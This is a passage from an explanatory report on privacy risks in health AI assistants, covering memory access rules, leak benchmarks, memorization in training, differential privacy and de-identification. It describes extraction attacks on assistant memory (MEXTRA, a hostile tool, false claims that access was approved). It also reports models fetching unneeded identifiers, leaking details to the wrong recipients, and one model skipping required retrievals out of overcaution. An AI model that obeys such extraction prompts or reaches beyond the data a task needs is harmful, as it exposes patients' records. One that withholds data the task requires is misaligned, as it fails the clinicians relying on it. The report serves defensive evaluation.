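6. Log the access. The entry records who asked, about whom, for what purpose, which kinds of data the software retrieved and where the answer went. It should leave out the values themselves, because a log full of HIV results is one more copy to protect.

The fourth step is stricter than US law. HIPAA has a "minimum necessary" standard, but *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) points out that the standard exempts treatment and that organisations apply it by role rather than to each request. The stricter rule makes sense for software because software can read thousands of records in the time a nurse takes to open one.

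*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes a rule for conversations that several people can read. The software labels each memory with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it, and uses the memory only if everyone who can see the current conversation is on that label. If a user mentions lithium in a private chat, the assistant can use that memory when she is alone but not in a group chat with her sister. If the software can't tell who is in the chat, it uses only memories that are open to everyone.

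By design, this rule blocks too much. Even if Dana has told her sister about the lithium, the assistant won't mention it in their group chat. The rule also works poorly for synthesized profiles, because a summary may mix facts meant for different audiences. Liu's software withholds such summaries from everyone except the owner. The job application needs a separate check, since Dana is alone when she asks for it.

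### Why an instruction to keep a secret is weaker

If a record never enters the prompt, no request can extract it from the assistant's memory, although the model may still reproduce data from its training. Developers can instead give the model all the data and instruct it to disclose only what the user may see. This takes much less work, but the model must then apply the instruction correctly in every reply, however the request is worded.

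*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) shows how much can leak once a record is in the prompt. Its main health test used EHRAgent, a program that lets clinicians question electronic health records in ordinary language. For each new question, EHRAgent retrieves four similar past questions as examples. The researchers stored in its memory 200 questions based on a hospital database, with no separation between users. They then used an attack called MEXTRA, sending 30 messages designed to make EHRAgent repeat what it had retrieved, and obtained 50 of the 200 stored questions.

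The 30 messages made EHRAgent retrieve 55 different questions, and it disclosed 50 of them. The other 145 questions in memory stayed private only because the software never retrieved them. Using one common method to match questions by meaning instead of spelling reduced the number extracted from 50 to 20, because the messages then retrieved fewer different questions.

Separating memory by user would have greatly limited this attack, as the researchers acknowledge. But separation doesn't protect against a hostile tool that the assistant uses on behalf of a legitimate user. The request passes the access check because it comes from that user, and the data leaves through the tool. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes such an attack, which extracted up to 80% of stored records, and 47% when users triggered it only 20 times.

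Lee and colleagues tested health assistants in 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patients. The models could fetch clinical data, laboratory results, or identifiers such as the patient's name, address and social security number. Five of the nine tasks, including one about the stage of a patient's kidney disease, did not require identifiers, and the researchers counted how often the models fetched them anyway.

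DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 24.4% of these trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. These figures exclude a condition in which the models were instructed to gather everything. A strict written policy reduced the rates to 1.3% to 6.7%. But when the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved the access, the three models fetched identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. A person's role therefore has to come from the login system.

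Under the strict policy, between 48% and 93% of these unnecessary retrievals left no identifier in the answer. A reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them, so testers also have to inspect the access log.

The other two models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers unnecessarily, and GPT-5.5 never did so once it was told not to. Instructions may therefore work well with the best models, although the researchers tried only one wording of each prompt on these two. Claude was also sometimes too cautious, and with a simple instruction it skipped 15.4% of the identifier retrievals its tasks required.

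Checking each retrieval before it happened worked well even for a weaker model. Under the strict policy alone, DeepSeek still accessed data unnecessarily, without revealing it in the answer, in 3.72% of trials. Having DeepSeek review its own requests cut this to about 0.02%, and having Claude review them cut it to zero. A fixed rule that blocked the identifier tool for tasks that didn't need it also cut it to zero. However, the researchers gave the rule the correct label for every task, and gave the reviewing models the criterion behind those labels. Software in a real clinic would often have to infer the task from what the person typed.

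### A permission table for one clinic

Leo, a hypothetical 16-year-old, has a positive HIV result and a psychotherapy note in his clinic's record. State law lets him consent to HIV testing and treatment without his parents. The table below shows a hypothetical policy for the clinic's assistant.

| Who is asking | Appointments | HIV result | Psychotherapy note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | All of his own | Yes | No; the assistant refers him to the therapist |
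| His mother | Only visits that aren't confidential | Only if Leo agrees | No |
| Receptionist | Time, place and length, but not the reason | No | No |
| Doctor treating Leo | Yes | Yes | Only with a signed authorization |
| Billing program | Dates and billing codes | Only the codes the claim requires | No; session date and length only |

The doctor can see Leo's HIV result but not the psychotherapy note, because HIPAA gives such notes special protection. HIPAA defines them narrowly as a therapist's own notes on what a patient discussed in counselling, kept apart from the main record. The definition excludes diagnoses, medication, treatment plans and session times, so the doctor can still learn that Leo has depression and what he takes for it. If the therapist writes the same notes in the main record, they lose this protection, so an assistant that checks only a document's title may withhold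 an unprotected note or release a protected one.

The restriction in the HIV row is harder to enforce because other data also reveals Leo's HIV status. If his mother asks which pills he takes, a complete list would include his HIV drugs. A saved memory such as "worried about telling his partner" could be almost as revealing. The restriction therefore has to cover prescriptions, follow-up tests, referral letters and everything the assistant writes after reading them.

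A refusal can also reveal private information. In one test from *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants whose memory several people share, a relative asked whether a chart was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. One system classified its reply as redacted, but the reply still linked the patient to the infection chart. Liu's software avoids part of this problem by giving the same "not found" response whether an item is missing or the user isn't allowed to see it. A fixed reply listing what any parent can see would work better for Leo's mother, because it would be the same for every parent and the clinic wouldn't have to tell her something false.

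The clinic can't prevent every disclosure by limiting the assistant. A claim for HIV treatment usually needs a diagnosis code, and Leo's insurer may send a statement about the claim to the parent who holds the policy. Staff would have to ask the insurer to send Leo's statements elsewhere.

The table also needs an exception for emergencies. If Leo arrives unconscious, a doctor who has never treated him may need his medication list at once. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) argues that emergency access should take the clinical situation into account, limit what is disclosed and leave someone accountable afterwards. In practice, the doctor could give a reason and see the main record for a few hours. Doing so would alert the clinic's privacy officer.

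### Private details in messages to other people

*CIMemories* is the best-known test of tasks like Dana's job application. To build it, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with about 147 personal details each, on matters such as health, money and legal trouble. They put all of a person's details in the prompt as memories and asked a model to write messages for about 45 purposes, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to an emergency room. On average, a message needed about seven of the details, while about 84 were inappropriate to share with the recipient.

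The researchers used GPT-5 to label which details were appropriate. It answered as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Another model then checked the messages for leaks. It counted a detail only if the message stated it in full, so the results exclude hints.

The main measure is the share of details that a model gave to an inappropriate recipient at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each task. The second column below shows how many of the necessary details the messages included.

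| Model | Details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's 25.1% is the share of inappropriate details that leaked at least once, not the share of messages that leaked something. Each detail was inappropriate in about 26 tasks, so with five attempts at each it had about 130 chances to leak. A leak rate of 0.2% per chance would produce the 25%. At that rate, because each prompt held about 84 inappropriate details, roughly one message in six would disclose at least one of them if leaks were independent. With a single attempt per task, GPT-5's figure rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. A short trial of an assistant can therefore miss leaks that would appear over a year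 of use.

Many of the leaked details belonged to a general subject that was relevant to the message. One message to a financial aid office about a change in a man's finances included the date his doctor had raised the dose of his blood pressure drug. Telling GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum reduced leaks but also made the messages less complete. When the researchers added more inappropriate details to memory, leaks increased and completeness stayed the same, which is a good reason to retrieve less.

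These models are now old, and some later work is more encouraging. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge what suits each context. After 48 CIMemories tasks, its leak figure was below 5%, compared with about 26% without the training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that extra training that looks harmless, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make it worse at keeping private memories out of unrelated tasks. A good test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a reviewer should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

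Workplace assistants have similar problems. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) simulated office tasks and found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9% among leading models. *PiSAs* (2026) tested systems with several users and found many cases in which a detail was relevant to the task but reached a user who shouldn't have had access to it. A relevance check would not catch these leaks.

### When patients, relatives and staff share one memory

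*GateMem* simulated 21 medical cases with an average of 15 people and 204 messages each. Patients, relatives, receptionists, pharmacists and clinicians all added to one memory. The paper then tested the assistant with 579 questions. In 210 of them, the person asking was entitled to the answer. In 192, the person asked for information they were not allowed to have, and in 177, they tried to recover something a user had asked the assistant to forget. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

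| How the assistant used memory | Useful answers | Access violations | Deletion failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Retrieval by similarity | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Retrieval with access rules attached | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Mem0, a widely used memory product | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% |

Adding access rules to ordinary retrieval cut violations by more than half, but it also lost over 40% of the useful answers. Giving the model the whole history was about as safe as adding access rules, and far more useful. This seems to contradict the advice to filter information before the model sees it.

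The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because none of these designs enforced access outside the model. The access rules mostly helped the model identify who could see what, but the model still made the decision. People in the simulation also granted and withdrew permission in ordinary messages, so software that retrieved only a few snippets could miss the message that changed the rules. A clinic can avoid this by keeping permissions in a separate table that the software always checks. Even with the whole history, GPT-5.4 failed about 20 of the 192 access tests (about 10%), which is far too many for a real clinic. The older GPT-4o-mini failed 24.0%.

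In the tests with GPT-4o-mini, the failures often involved indirect questions, confusion between patients, or clinicians who weren't assigned to the patient. A reviewer should test requests like these, because a direct question from a stranger is the easiest to refuse.

Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contextual Candour* that filtering is difficult because records mix sensitive and ordinary facts in the same paragraph, and labelling every sentence for every role is impractical in a large organisation. They instead let the model read the full record and train it to vary how much detail it gives to administrators, clinical support staff and medical staff. On clinical and business records, their models gave a suitable level of detail in 53% to 90% of cases, compared with 7% to 51% for the alternatives they tried.

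Mixed text is difficult to filter, as they say, but even their best results give at least one answer in ten at the wrong level, and the method needs another system to establish the user's role. It seems suitable for deciding how much of a treatment plan to explain to a receptionist. But the clinic knows in advance who may see Leo's HIV result, and labelling a few dozen sensitive tests and drugs is much less work than labelling every sentence.

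### What each design choice costs

| Design choice | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate health memory | Health details in unrelated chats | Useful facts, such as an allergy, stay out too |
| Masking before storage | Names and numbers visible to anyone who reads the store | Forms and letters need a separate lookup |
| Storage on the device | Access through the company | A lost or shared phone exposes or loses the history |
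| Encryption with keys the user holds | Use of a stolen or seized copy | A lost key means a lost history |
| Narrow permissions for apps | Data an app fetches without needing it | More consent screens and less complete answers |
| Expiry dates | Old facts that build up | The assistant may forget something important |

ChatGPT uses one shared memory by default, but users can create a project for health conversations and switch on project-only memory, as OpenAI suggests on its health help page. This would keep what ChatGPT remembers about Dana's lithium out of her job application. It wouldn't isolate her hospital records, since ChatGPT can use connected data in any chat if her permission setting allows it. A developer could also keep health memory separate but let other chats use a short list of safety facts, such as allergies. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*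 (2026) notes that earlier privacy tests, including CIMemories, gave models one flat list of memories, so they show little about how well grouping memories by subject works.

Yoon and colleagues mask personal identifiers before their health assistant stores a record. If someone stole the stored records, Dana's name would be missing, but her quasi-identifiers would remain. Masking also doesn't protect Dana in the job application, because the assistant is using her account, which identifies her.

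Storing memories on the user's device helps most if the model runs there too, because otherwise the device has to send the relevant memories to the company with each question. The Tom's Guide article *Forget uploading your medical records to ChatGPT* describes a developer's guide to building a medical records app that works entirely offline on a Mac. No company would hold the records, but anyone with the computer's password could still read them. Models small enough to run on a laptop are also generally weaker than the best online ones.

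OpenAI encrypts all chats and adds further encryption for connected health data. This helps protect the data if someone steals a disk, but OpenAI's own software has to decrypt it to answer a question. If Dana alone held the key, the company couldn't read her stored memories between sessions or hand over a readable copy. It also couldn't compile a profile in the background or restore her history if she lost the key. The text would still be readable on the computer running the model, so her protection would depend on how well the company secured that computer and whether it kept a copy of the text.

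US hospital portals connect to apps through a standard called SMART on FHIR. FHIR defines the format of the records, and SMART defines how an app asks for access to them. Each request lists "scopes", which specify the access the app wants. The scope `patient/*.rs` lets an app read and search every type of record available for one patient, while `patient/Observation.rs` covers only observations, such as laboratory results and vital signs. Newer versions of the standard also let an app ask for laboratory results alone.

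HIV results and kidney tests are both laboratory results, so a patient can't share the kidney tests and withhold the HIV result by choosing which categories of data to share. The hospital would have to tag and filter the HIV result separately. Reviewers should also look for the scope `offline_access`, which lets an app keep fetching data when the user isn't present. An app that answers one question about one blood test doesn't need it.

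Scopes control what an app can fetch, but not where the assistant sends it. Controlling the destination requires a check on outgoing messages, as the tests of Gemini's email showed. OpenAI has testers try to defeat ChatGPT's version of this check, but OpenAI's help page gives no failure rate.

Expiry dates work best when they depend on the type of fact. An appointment time could expire after a month and a passing symptom after six months, while a penicillin allergy should never expire without a warning. Letting software judge which conversations matter is riskier. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) tested memory systems that skipped conversations users wouldn't need again. With perfect information about which ones to skip, the systems kept much more of what mattered, but the available methods of guessing brought only small gains. The goal was to save space rather than protect privacy,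 but an expiry rule based on guesses about importance would face the same problem.

### How to read a test that finds no leaks

Suppose a supplier reports that 300 attempts to make an assistant disclose something produced no leaks. At 95% confidence, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 leaks in a million similar requests. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 300 attempts, that is 1 − 0.05^(1/300). Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

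| Attempts with no leaks | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Leaks per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single leak in 300 attempts raises the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the test catches every leak. If the grader detects only half of them, as could happen when leaks are hints or paraphrases, the limit for a test of 300 attempts with no detected leaks doubles to 2%.

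The attempts must also be independent, and in large tests they often aren't. Claude Opus 4.8's clean result in Lee and colleagues' experiment covers 14,000 trials, which would put the limit at about 0.02% if all were independent. But those trials were 140 combinations of task, wording and policy, each repeated for 100 patients. If the patient made no difference to the model's decision, there were only 140 independent results and the limit is about 2.1%. The true limit is probably between the two.

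The number of attempts matters less for a filter that follows a fixed rule. Liu reports no leaks in 79 synthetic scenarios, for which the formula would give a limit of 3.7%. But Liu's software compares two lists of people and always gives the same answer for the same lists. It can fail if part of the program retrieves memories without comparing the lists, or if the lists are wrong. Liu therefore checked every route by which a memory could reach the prompt, and a reviewer should ask for that check before asking for more attempts.

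An overall limit on the leak rate can also hide a serious problem for one group. If the supplier divided its 300 attempts equally among the five kinds of user in Leo's clinic, only 60 involved a parent. Even if none of those 60 caused a leak, the leak rate when parents ask could still be as high as 4.9%. The supplier should report results for each role and sensitive type of record, and run more attempts where a leak would do the most harm.

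## Deciding whether health conversations may be used to train models

Access rules work on stored records because each item is separate, so software can find a saved memory, withhold it from a particular reader, or erase it. Software can't do this with what a model has learned from a conversation. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next word of a text and adjusts the model's weights slightly after each attempt. One conversation shifts a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and other people's conversations then shift the same weights again, so the weights hold no separate record of Dana's chat that anyone could look up and remove.

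Training on a chat can also expose it to more people than saving it as a memory. An assistant adds Dana's saved memories only to her own prompts, but it uses the same weights to answer every user. If the model has memorized one of her chats, a stranger might be able to extract it. Login checks would not prevent this, because the software isn't retrieving a record.

Memory doesn't depend on training, so a company can offer it without training models on the stored data. Training on Dana's chats would mainly improve answers for other people.

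### What one clinical model revealed

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes still contained names and dates. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive conditions or events in their history, including HIV, bipolar disorder and abortion. The researchers then gave the model facts that different attackers might know about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked what the note disclosed.

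| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average AUROC | Gap from similar patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, job, marital status, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some medications | A pharmacist or carer | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician, practice location | Billing staff, or someone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 | 0.22 |

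AUROC measures how well a test separates two groups. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with HIV and one without, it is the chance that the model's output points more strongly to HIV for the patient who has it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Given only the visit details in the last row, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, compared with about 0.62 and 0.50 for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. The model had therefore learned something about these particular patients beyond what their age or sex would suggest.

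When given the details of a patient's visit, the model also copied at least one run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from that patient's training notes in 95.9% of its outputs. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, although the prompt described a single visit. The details in an appointment reminder could thus lead the model to reveal something a patient had told her doctor years earlier.

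The 0.82 for HIV is easy to misread. Ronaghi and colleagues calculated it only from outputs that referred to HIV, which were about a third of outputs on average across all the prompts. When the model disclosed HIV after seeing the visit details, it was always right, but nearly half of the patients in that test had HIV. If only one patient in a hundred had it, and the model named HIV for half of those patients and for 1% of everyone else, about two thirds of its HIV disclosures would be wrong.

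Template text, such as section headings and "Negative for chest pain", made up 36% of the memorized tokens, so a raw memorization rate overstates the harm to patients. But doctors often paste old notes into new ones, which can repeat revealing details too. Among passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes, which probably made them easier to memorize.

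Persistent memory could create the same repetition in chats. If an assistant mentions Dana's lithium in thirty conversations and the company trains a model on all of them, the fact appears thirty times in the training data.

### Telling memorization from medical knowledge

A model can predict a patient's diagnosis without having memorized it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a kind of immune cell, which is a reasonable medical inference. The same model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of attempts for a 48-year-old when the prompt included little besides a history of falls, which is harder to explain that way.

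EHRMamba2 was trained on coded hospital records rather than written notes. To test whether it had memorized patients or learned general patterns, the researchers removed codes directly related to a sensitive condition from the prompt and looked for patients whose condition the model still produced in more than 30% of attempts. They then changed a personal detail, such as age. If the prediction holds for people of similar ages, the model is probably using a general pattern, but if a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorized one patient.

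When the prompt included only demographic details, no patient crossed the 30% threshold. For mental health conditions, 8 patients did when the prompt included the first 10 codes of their record, and 202 did with 50 codes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* (MIT News) that an attacker who needs a dozen laboratory results to extract anything poses little risk, because they already have the sensitive data. Her argument is persuasive for EHRMamba2 but doesn't apply to the model trained on family practice notes, because an appointment reminder contains no laboratory results.

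The age test is imperfect because alcohol problems vary with age, so a changed prediction may reflect that pattern rather than memorization. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a random letter, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patients' coded records and training a model on them. The letter has no medical meaning, so a model can predict it only by memorizing the patient's record.

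The main model scored an AUROC of 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others, so it had memorized a little. A second model, deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorization. In a separate test with real diagnoses, the main model produced "depression" in 16.4% of attempts for training patients who had it and in 16.8% for patients it had never seen.

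These results are much more reassuring than those from the family practices, but the two models were very different. The one trained on notes was about 180 times larger and learned from free text that included names, while the model trained by Stibbe and colleagues learned from de-identified codes. Neither experiment shows which difference mattered most.

### What this means for large consumer assistants

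Results from small clinical models don't settle what a large consumer assistant would reveal. The family practice experiment was close to a worst case, because the model was trained on identifiable notes three times and had no later chatbot training. A consumer model might be trained on a health chat only once, among trillions of other words. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the memorized outputs of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights. But that test covered general training data, and nobody tried to extract a particular patient's information.

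However, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models memorized more, and that up to 87% of memorized passages survived further training on a new task. Training a model to act as a chatbot may make it less likely to copy text, but Ronaghi and colleagues warn that it could also make the model more likely to answer requests for private details.

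A company could test directly whether training on health conversations exposes information about users. It would pick some consenting users at random, leave their chats out of training, and simulate an attacker who tries to extract personal information from the model. It would then compare what the attacker learns about these users with what the attacker learns about similar users whose chats were included. A reviewer should ask for the result and for the facts the simulated attacker started with.

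### Leaving chats out, or asking first

A company can rule out leaks of health conversations through a model's weights only by not training on those conversations, but it then gives up whatever the model would have learned from them. Li and colleagues give some idea of the possible loss. They trained a model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system, and the share of test cases where its first diagnosis was correct rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. In kidney medicine the gain was about 12.6 percentage points.

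Training only with consent keeps part of that benefit, but it doesn't make the model less likely to memorize the chats of people who agree. Consent is also hard to withdraw, since turning the setting off protects only future chats. And if people with HIV or bipolar disorder are more likely to refuse, the model may improve least on questions like theirs.

### Cleaning the data first

De-identification should weaken an attack that starts with a name, because a model can't connect a diagnosis to a name that wasn't in its training data. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test this.

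The Yale experiment suggests how much sensitive information could remain after de-identification. The model was trained on records that had not been de-identified. When the researchers gave it the beginning of each record, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 901 names, across 10,000 responses. They also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the original notes and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. Another 98 details were sensitive but not standard identifiers, such as a history of drug use or a father's death. If similar software had been used to clean the records before training, it would probably have left in many of these identifiers and details.

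Removing duplicates takes fewer resources and loses less, but it has to remove the right repetition. Deleting template text improves a memorization score without protecting anyone. To protect Dana, a company would have to find the repeated mentions of lithium in her history, including the many reworded ones that a search for identical passages would miss. Li and colleagues recommend removing duplicates, mostly to reduce memorized boilerplate, but did not measure how much this would protect patients.

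In one study, stopping training at the right time helped limit memorization. The model diagnosed best after seven passes through the data, when its memorization rate was 7.5%. After ten passes, the rate was 11.6% and the diagnoses were worse.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. The usual method works out how each training example would change the weights, shrinks any change that is too large, adds the changes together, and then adds random noise to the total. The finished model should be much the same whether or not a given record was in the data. Formally, if D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results, then

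Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise this estimate to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is 88% when ε is 2 and 99.9% when ε is 7. An ε of 7 therefore guarantees very little, although real attackers usually learn much less than the limit allows.

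Training with differential privacy makes models less accurate, and three experiments show roughly how much. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) tested models on assigning diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) trained a chatbot on conversations between doctors and patients, then tested it on biomedical research questions. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on new Wikipedia articles and checked the claims it wrote about the same topics.

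| Test | Without the extra training | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis coding (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | Not reported | 0.52 | 0.33 (ε = 6) |
| Biomedical questions answered correctly | 55.4% | 64.2% | 54.6% (ε = 7) |
| Correct claims about AI topics | 32.9% | 37.7% | 31.6% (ε = 8) |

In the last two rows, private training removed the whole benefit. Bhujel's private chatbot answered "yes" to almost every question, as the model had done before any medical training. Its scores for how closely its replies resembled a doctor's fell much less, so anyone relying on those scores alone would have missed the problem.

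The privacy gain from differential privacy was harder to detect. Dufour and Duncan tried to identify which records were in the training data, and achieved an AUROC of 0.57 on the ordinary model and about 0.5, which is chance, on the models trained with differential privacy. In Bhujel's tests, similar attacks did little better than chance even without differential privacy.

Ramesh and colleagues found that their private models wrote false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn. A private model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data. This is a problem for medicine because a rare drug reaction mentioned by two people is statistically much like two people's secrets. Accuracy fell less on science articles, where the share of correct claims dropped from 56.1% to 53.5%. The model dates from 2021, so newer ones may do better.

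Google has trained a general model with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports no detectable memorization in tests on about a million training samples, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its ε of 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many conversations. If a person's chats fill ten sequences, the guarantee for that person can weaken to an ε of 20, which is too weak to be useful. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a company's ε covers one message, one conversation or everything from one user. Even an ε that covers everything from one user would not fully protect Dana's brother if he also discussed his kidneys on his own account.

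### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Retraining the model from scratch without those records is the sure way to do this, but *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as computationally infeasible for large models. Researchers have developed methods that need less computation because they adjust the existing weights.

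Hu and colleagues trained a model on invented details of 400 people, then used five such methods to remove some of those details. After one method, the model typically gave nonsense when asked for a postcode. But with full access to the model's internal scores, the researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes the method was meant to remove. Ordinary chatbot users don't have that access, but employees do, and so would anyone who stole the weights.

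Medical records add a difficulty because patients with the same disease have much in common. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) tested four unlearning methods on a model trained on 8,820 patient notes. When the patients to be removed were chosen at random, two methods left most of the information in place, and a third made the model repeat meaningless words. The fourth worked fairly well for up to 15% of the patients but wrecked the model at 20%. Removing some patients also damaged the model's information about others with the same condition. The smallest test removed 441 patients at once, whereas real requests would mostly arrive one at a time.

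For now, a promise to make a model "unlearn" a chat is much weaker than a promise to delete the chat. A company can more credibly promise to leave withdrawn chats out of the training data for its next model and to retire the old model by a stated date.

### Whether the benefit justifies the use

People ask chatbots about chest pain and drug doses whether or not the answers are good. If training on real conversations made those answers more accurate, it could prevent injuries, including among people who refused to share their own chats. On this view, a strict privacy rule also harms people, though nobody can identify them. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it changed its training terms in November.

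The evidence for this benefit comes from the Yale records, which included a doctor's diagnosis, and Bhujel's conversations, which included a doctor's replies. Dana's chats instead contain her questions and the model's answers, often with no sign of whether those answers were right. A company could still learn from them where people get confused or leave out something important, but we can't use the gains from hospital records to estimate how much chats would add.

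Some of the people discussed in health conversations have not agreed to let those conversations be used for training. A user who mentions her brother's diagnosis can choose whether her conversations are used, but her brother can't. Doctors also record family history without asking relatives, and few people object, because the information helps treat the patient and the doctor keeps it confidential. Training, however, uses the information to improve a product for everyone. Differential privacy could make the brother's diagnosis less likely to leak, but it wouldn't address his objection if he doesn't want a company to use information about his illness at all.

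Asking users to opt in, and leaving out passages about relatives, seems the fairest way to get some of the benefit of training. A large company could still collect enough data this way. If one in a hundred of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week agreed, OpenAI would have 2.3 million volunteers. The Yale researchers improved a model's diagnoses with 10,000 records. The volunteers would not be typical of all patients, so the company would have to check that answers also improved for groups who mostly refused. A hospital has even less reason to let a supplier train on its patients' chats by default, because those patients came for treatment and did not choose the supplier.

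## Removing identifiers from clinical text and stored memories

Companies that train models on health conversations, and hospitals that share notes with researchers, often promise to remove identifying details first. Identifiers are harder to find in free text than in labelled fields. On some kinds of text, the best tools now find about 99% of them, but one patient's history can contain thousands of identifiers, and a single one that the tool misses may be enough to identify her.

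### What Safe Harbor removes

Under HIPAA, hospitals and insurers can de-identify data through Expert Determination, in which a specialist judges the risk of re-identification, or Safe Harbor, which requires removing a fixed list of identifiers. The list appears in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR, the US government's online text of the regulation) and covers details about patients and their relatives, employers and household members.

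| Kinds of identifier (18 in all) | What has to go | What may stay |
|---|---|---|
| Names (1) | All names | |
| Places (1) | Anything smaller than a state, including street, city, county and ZIP code | The first three ZIP digits, if that area holds more than 20,000 people |
| Dates and ages (1) | Day and month of birth, admission, discharge, death and similar events; ages over 89 | The year; ages up to 89; "90 or older" |
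| Contact details (3) | Phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses | |
| Personal numbers (5) | Social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers | |
| Vehicles and devices (2) | Serial numbers and other identifiers, including number plates | |
| Online identifiers (2) | Web addresses, IP addresses | |
| Physical identifiers (2) | Fingerprints, voice prints and other biometrics; full-face photographs | |
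| Anything else unique (1) | Any other number, characteristic or code that singles someone out | A re-identification code that meets certain conditions |

The 20,000 threshold applies to the combined population of all ZIP codes that start with the same three digits. The name of Dana's town must be removed whatever its population, but those three digits can probably stay, because they usually cover many towns. HHS, the US health department, lists 17 three-digit areas below the threshold. That list uses the 2000 census, and HHS warns hospitals not to rely on it if newer figures exist.

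The rule applies equally to sentences in a doctor's note and to labelled fields. HHS also requires the removal of parts of identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Clinicians' names may stay. An unexplained "Newark, NJ" in an intake note may also stay if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address or the place where she crashed her car.

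Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. A hospital that knows the record includes this occupation can't de-identify it just by removing the name.

HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone, and having read studies about re-identification doesn't count. A hospital that removes the listed identifiers without checking the rest will usually satisfy the rule, even though people can sometimes be recognised from what is left.

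### One note, step by step

Suppose Dana's clinic wants to give researchers this invented note:

> 14 October 2026. Dana Wierzba (MRN 4471902), 52, drives the number 9 school bus in Harlow Falls. Lithium 0.9 on 12 October, up from 0.7 on 14 April. No sign of Parkinson's disease. Brother Tomek has polycystic kidneys. Ms Wierzba agreed to repeat the test. Call her on 555-0142.

It contains ten identifiers: three dates, two mentions of Dana's name, her record number, her town, her bus route, her brother's name and her phone number. Bus routes aren't on the list, but if only one person drives the number 9, the route probably counts as a unique characteristic. The phrase "drives a school bus" can stay.

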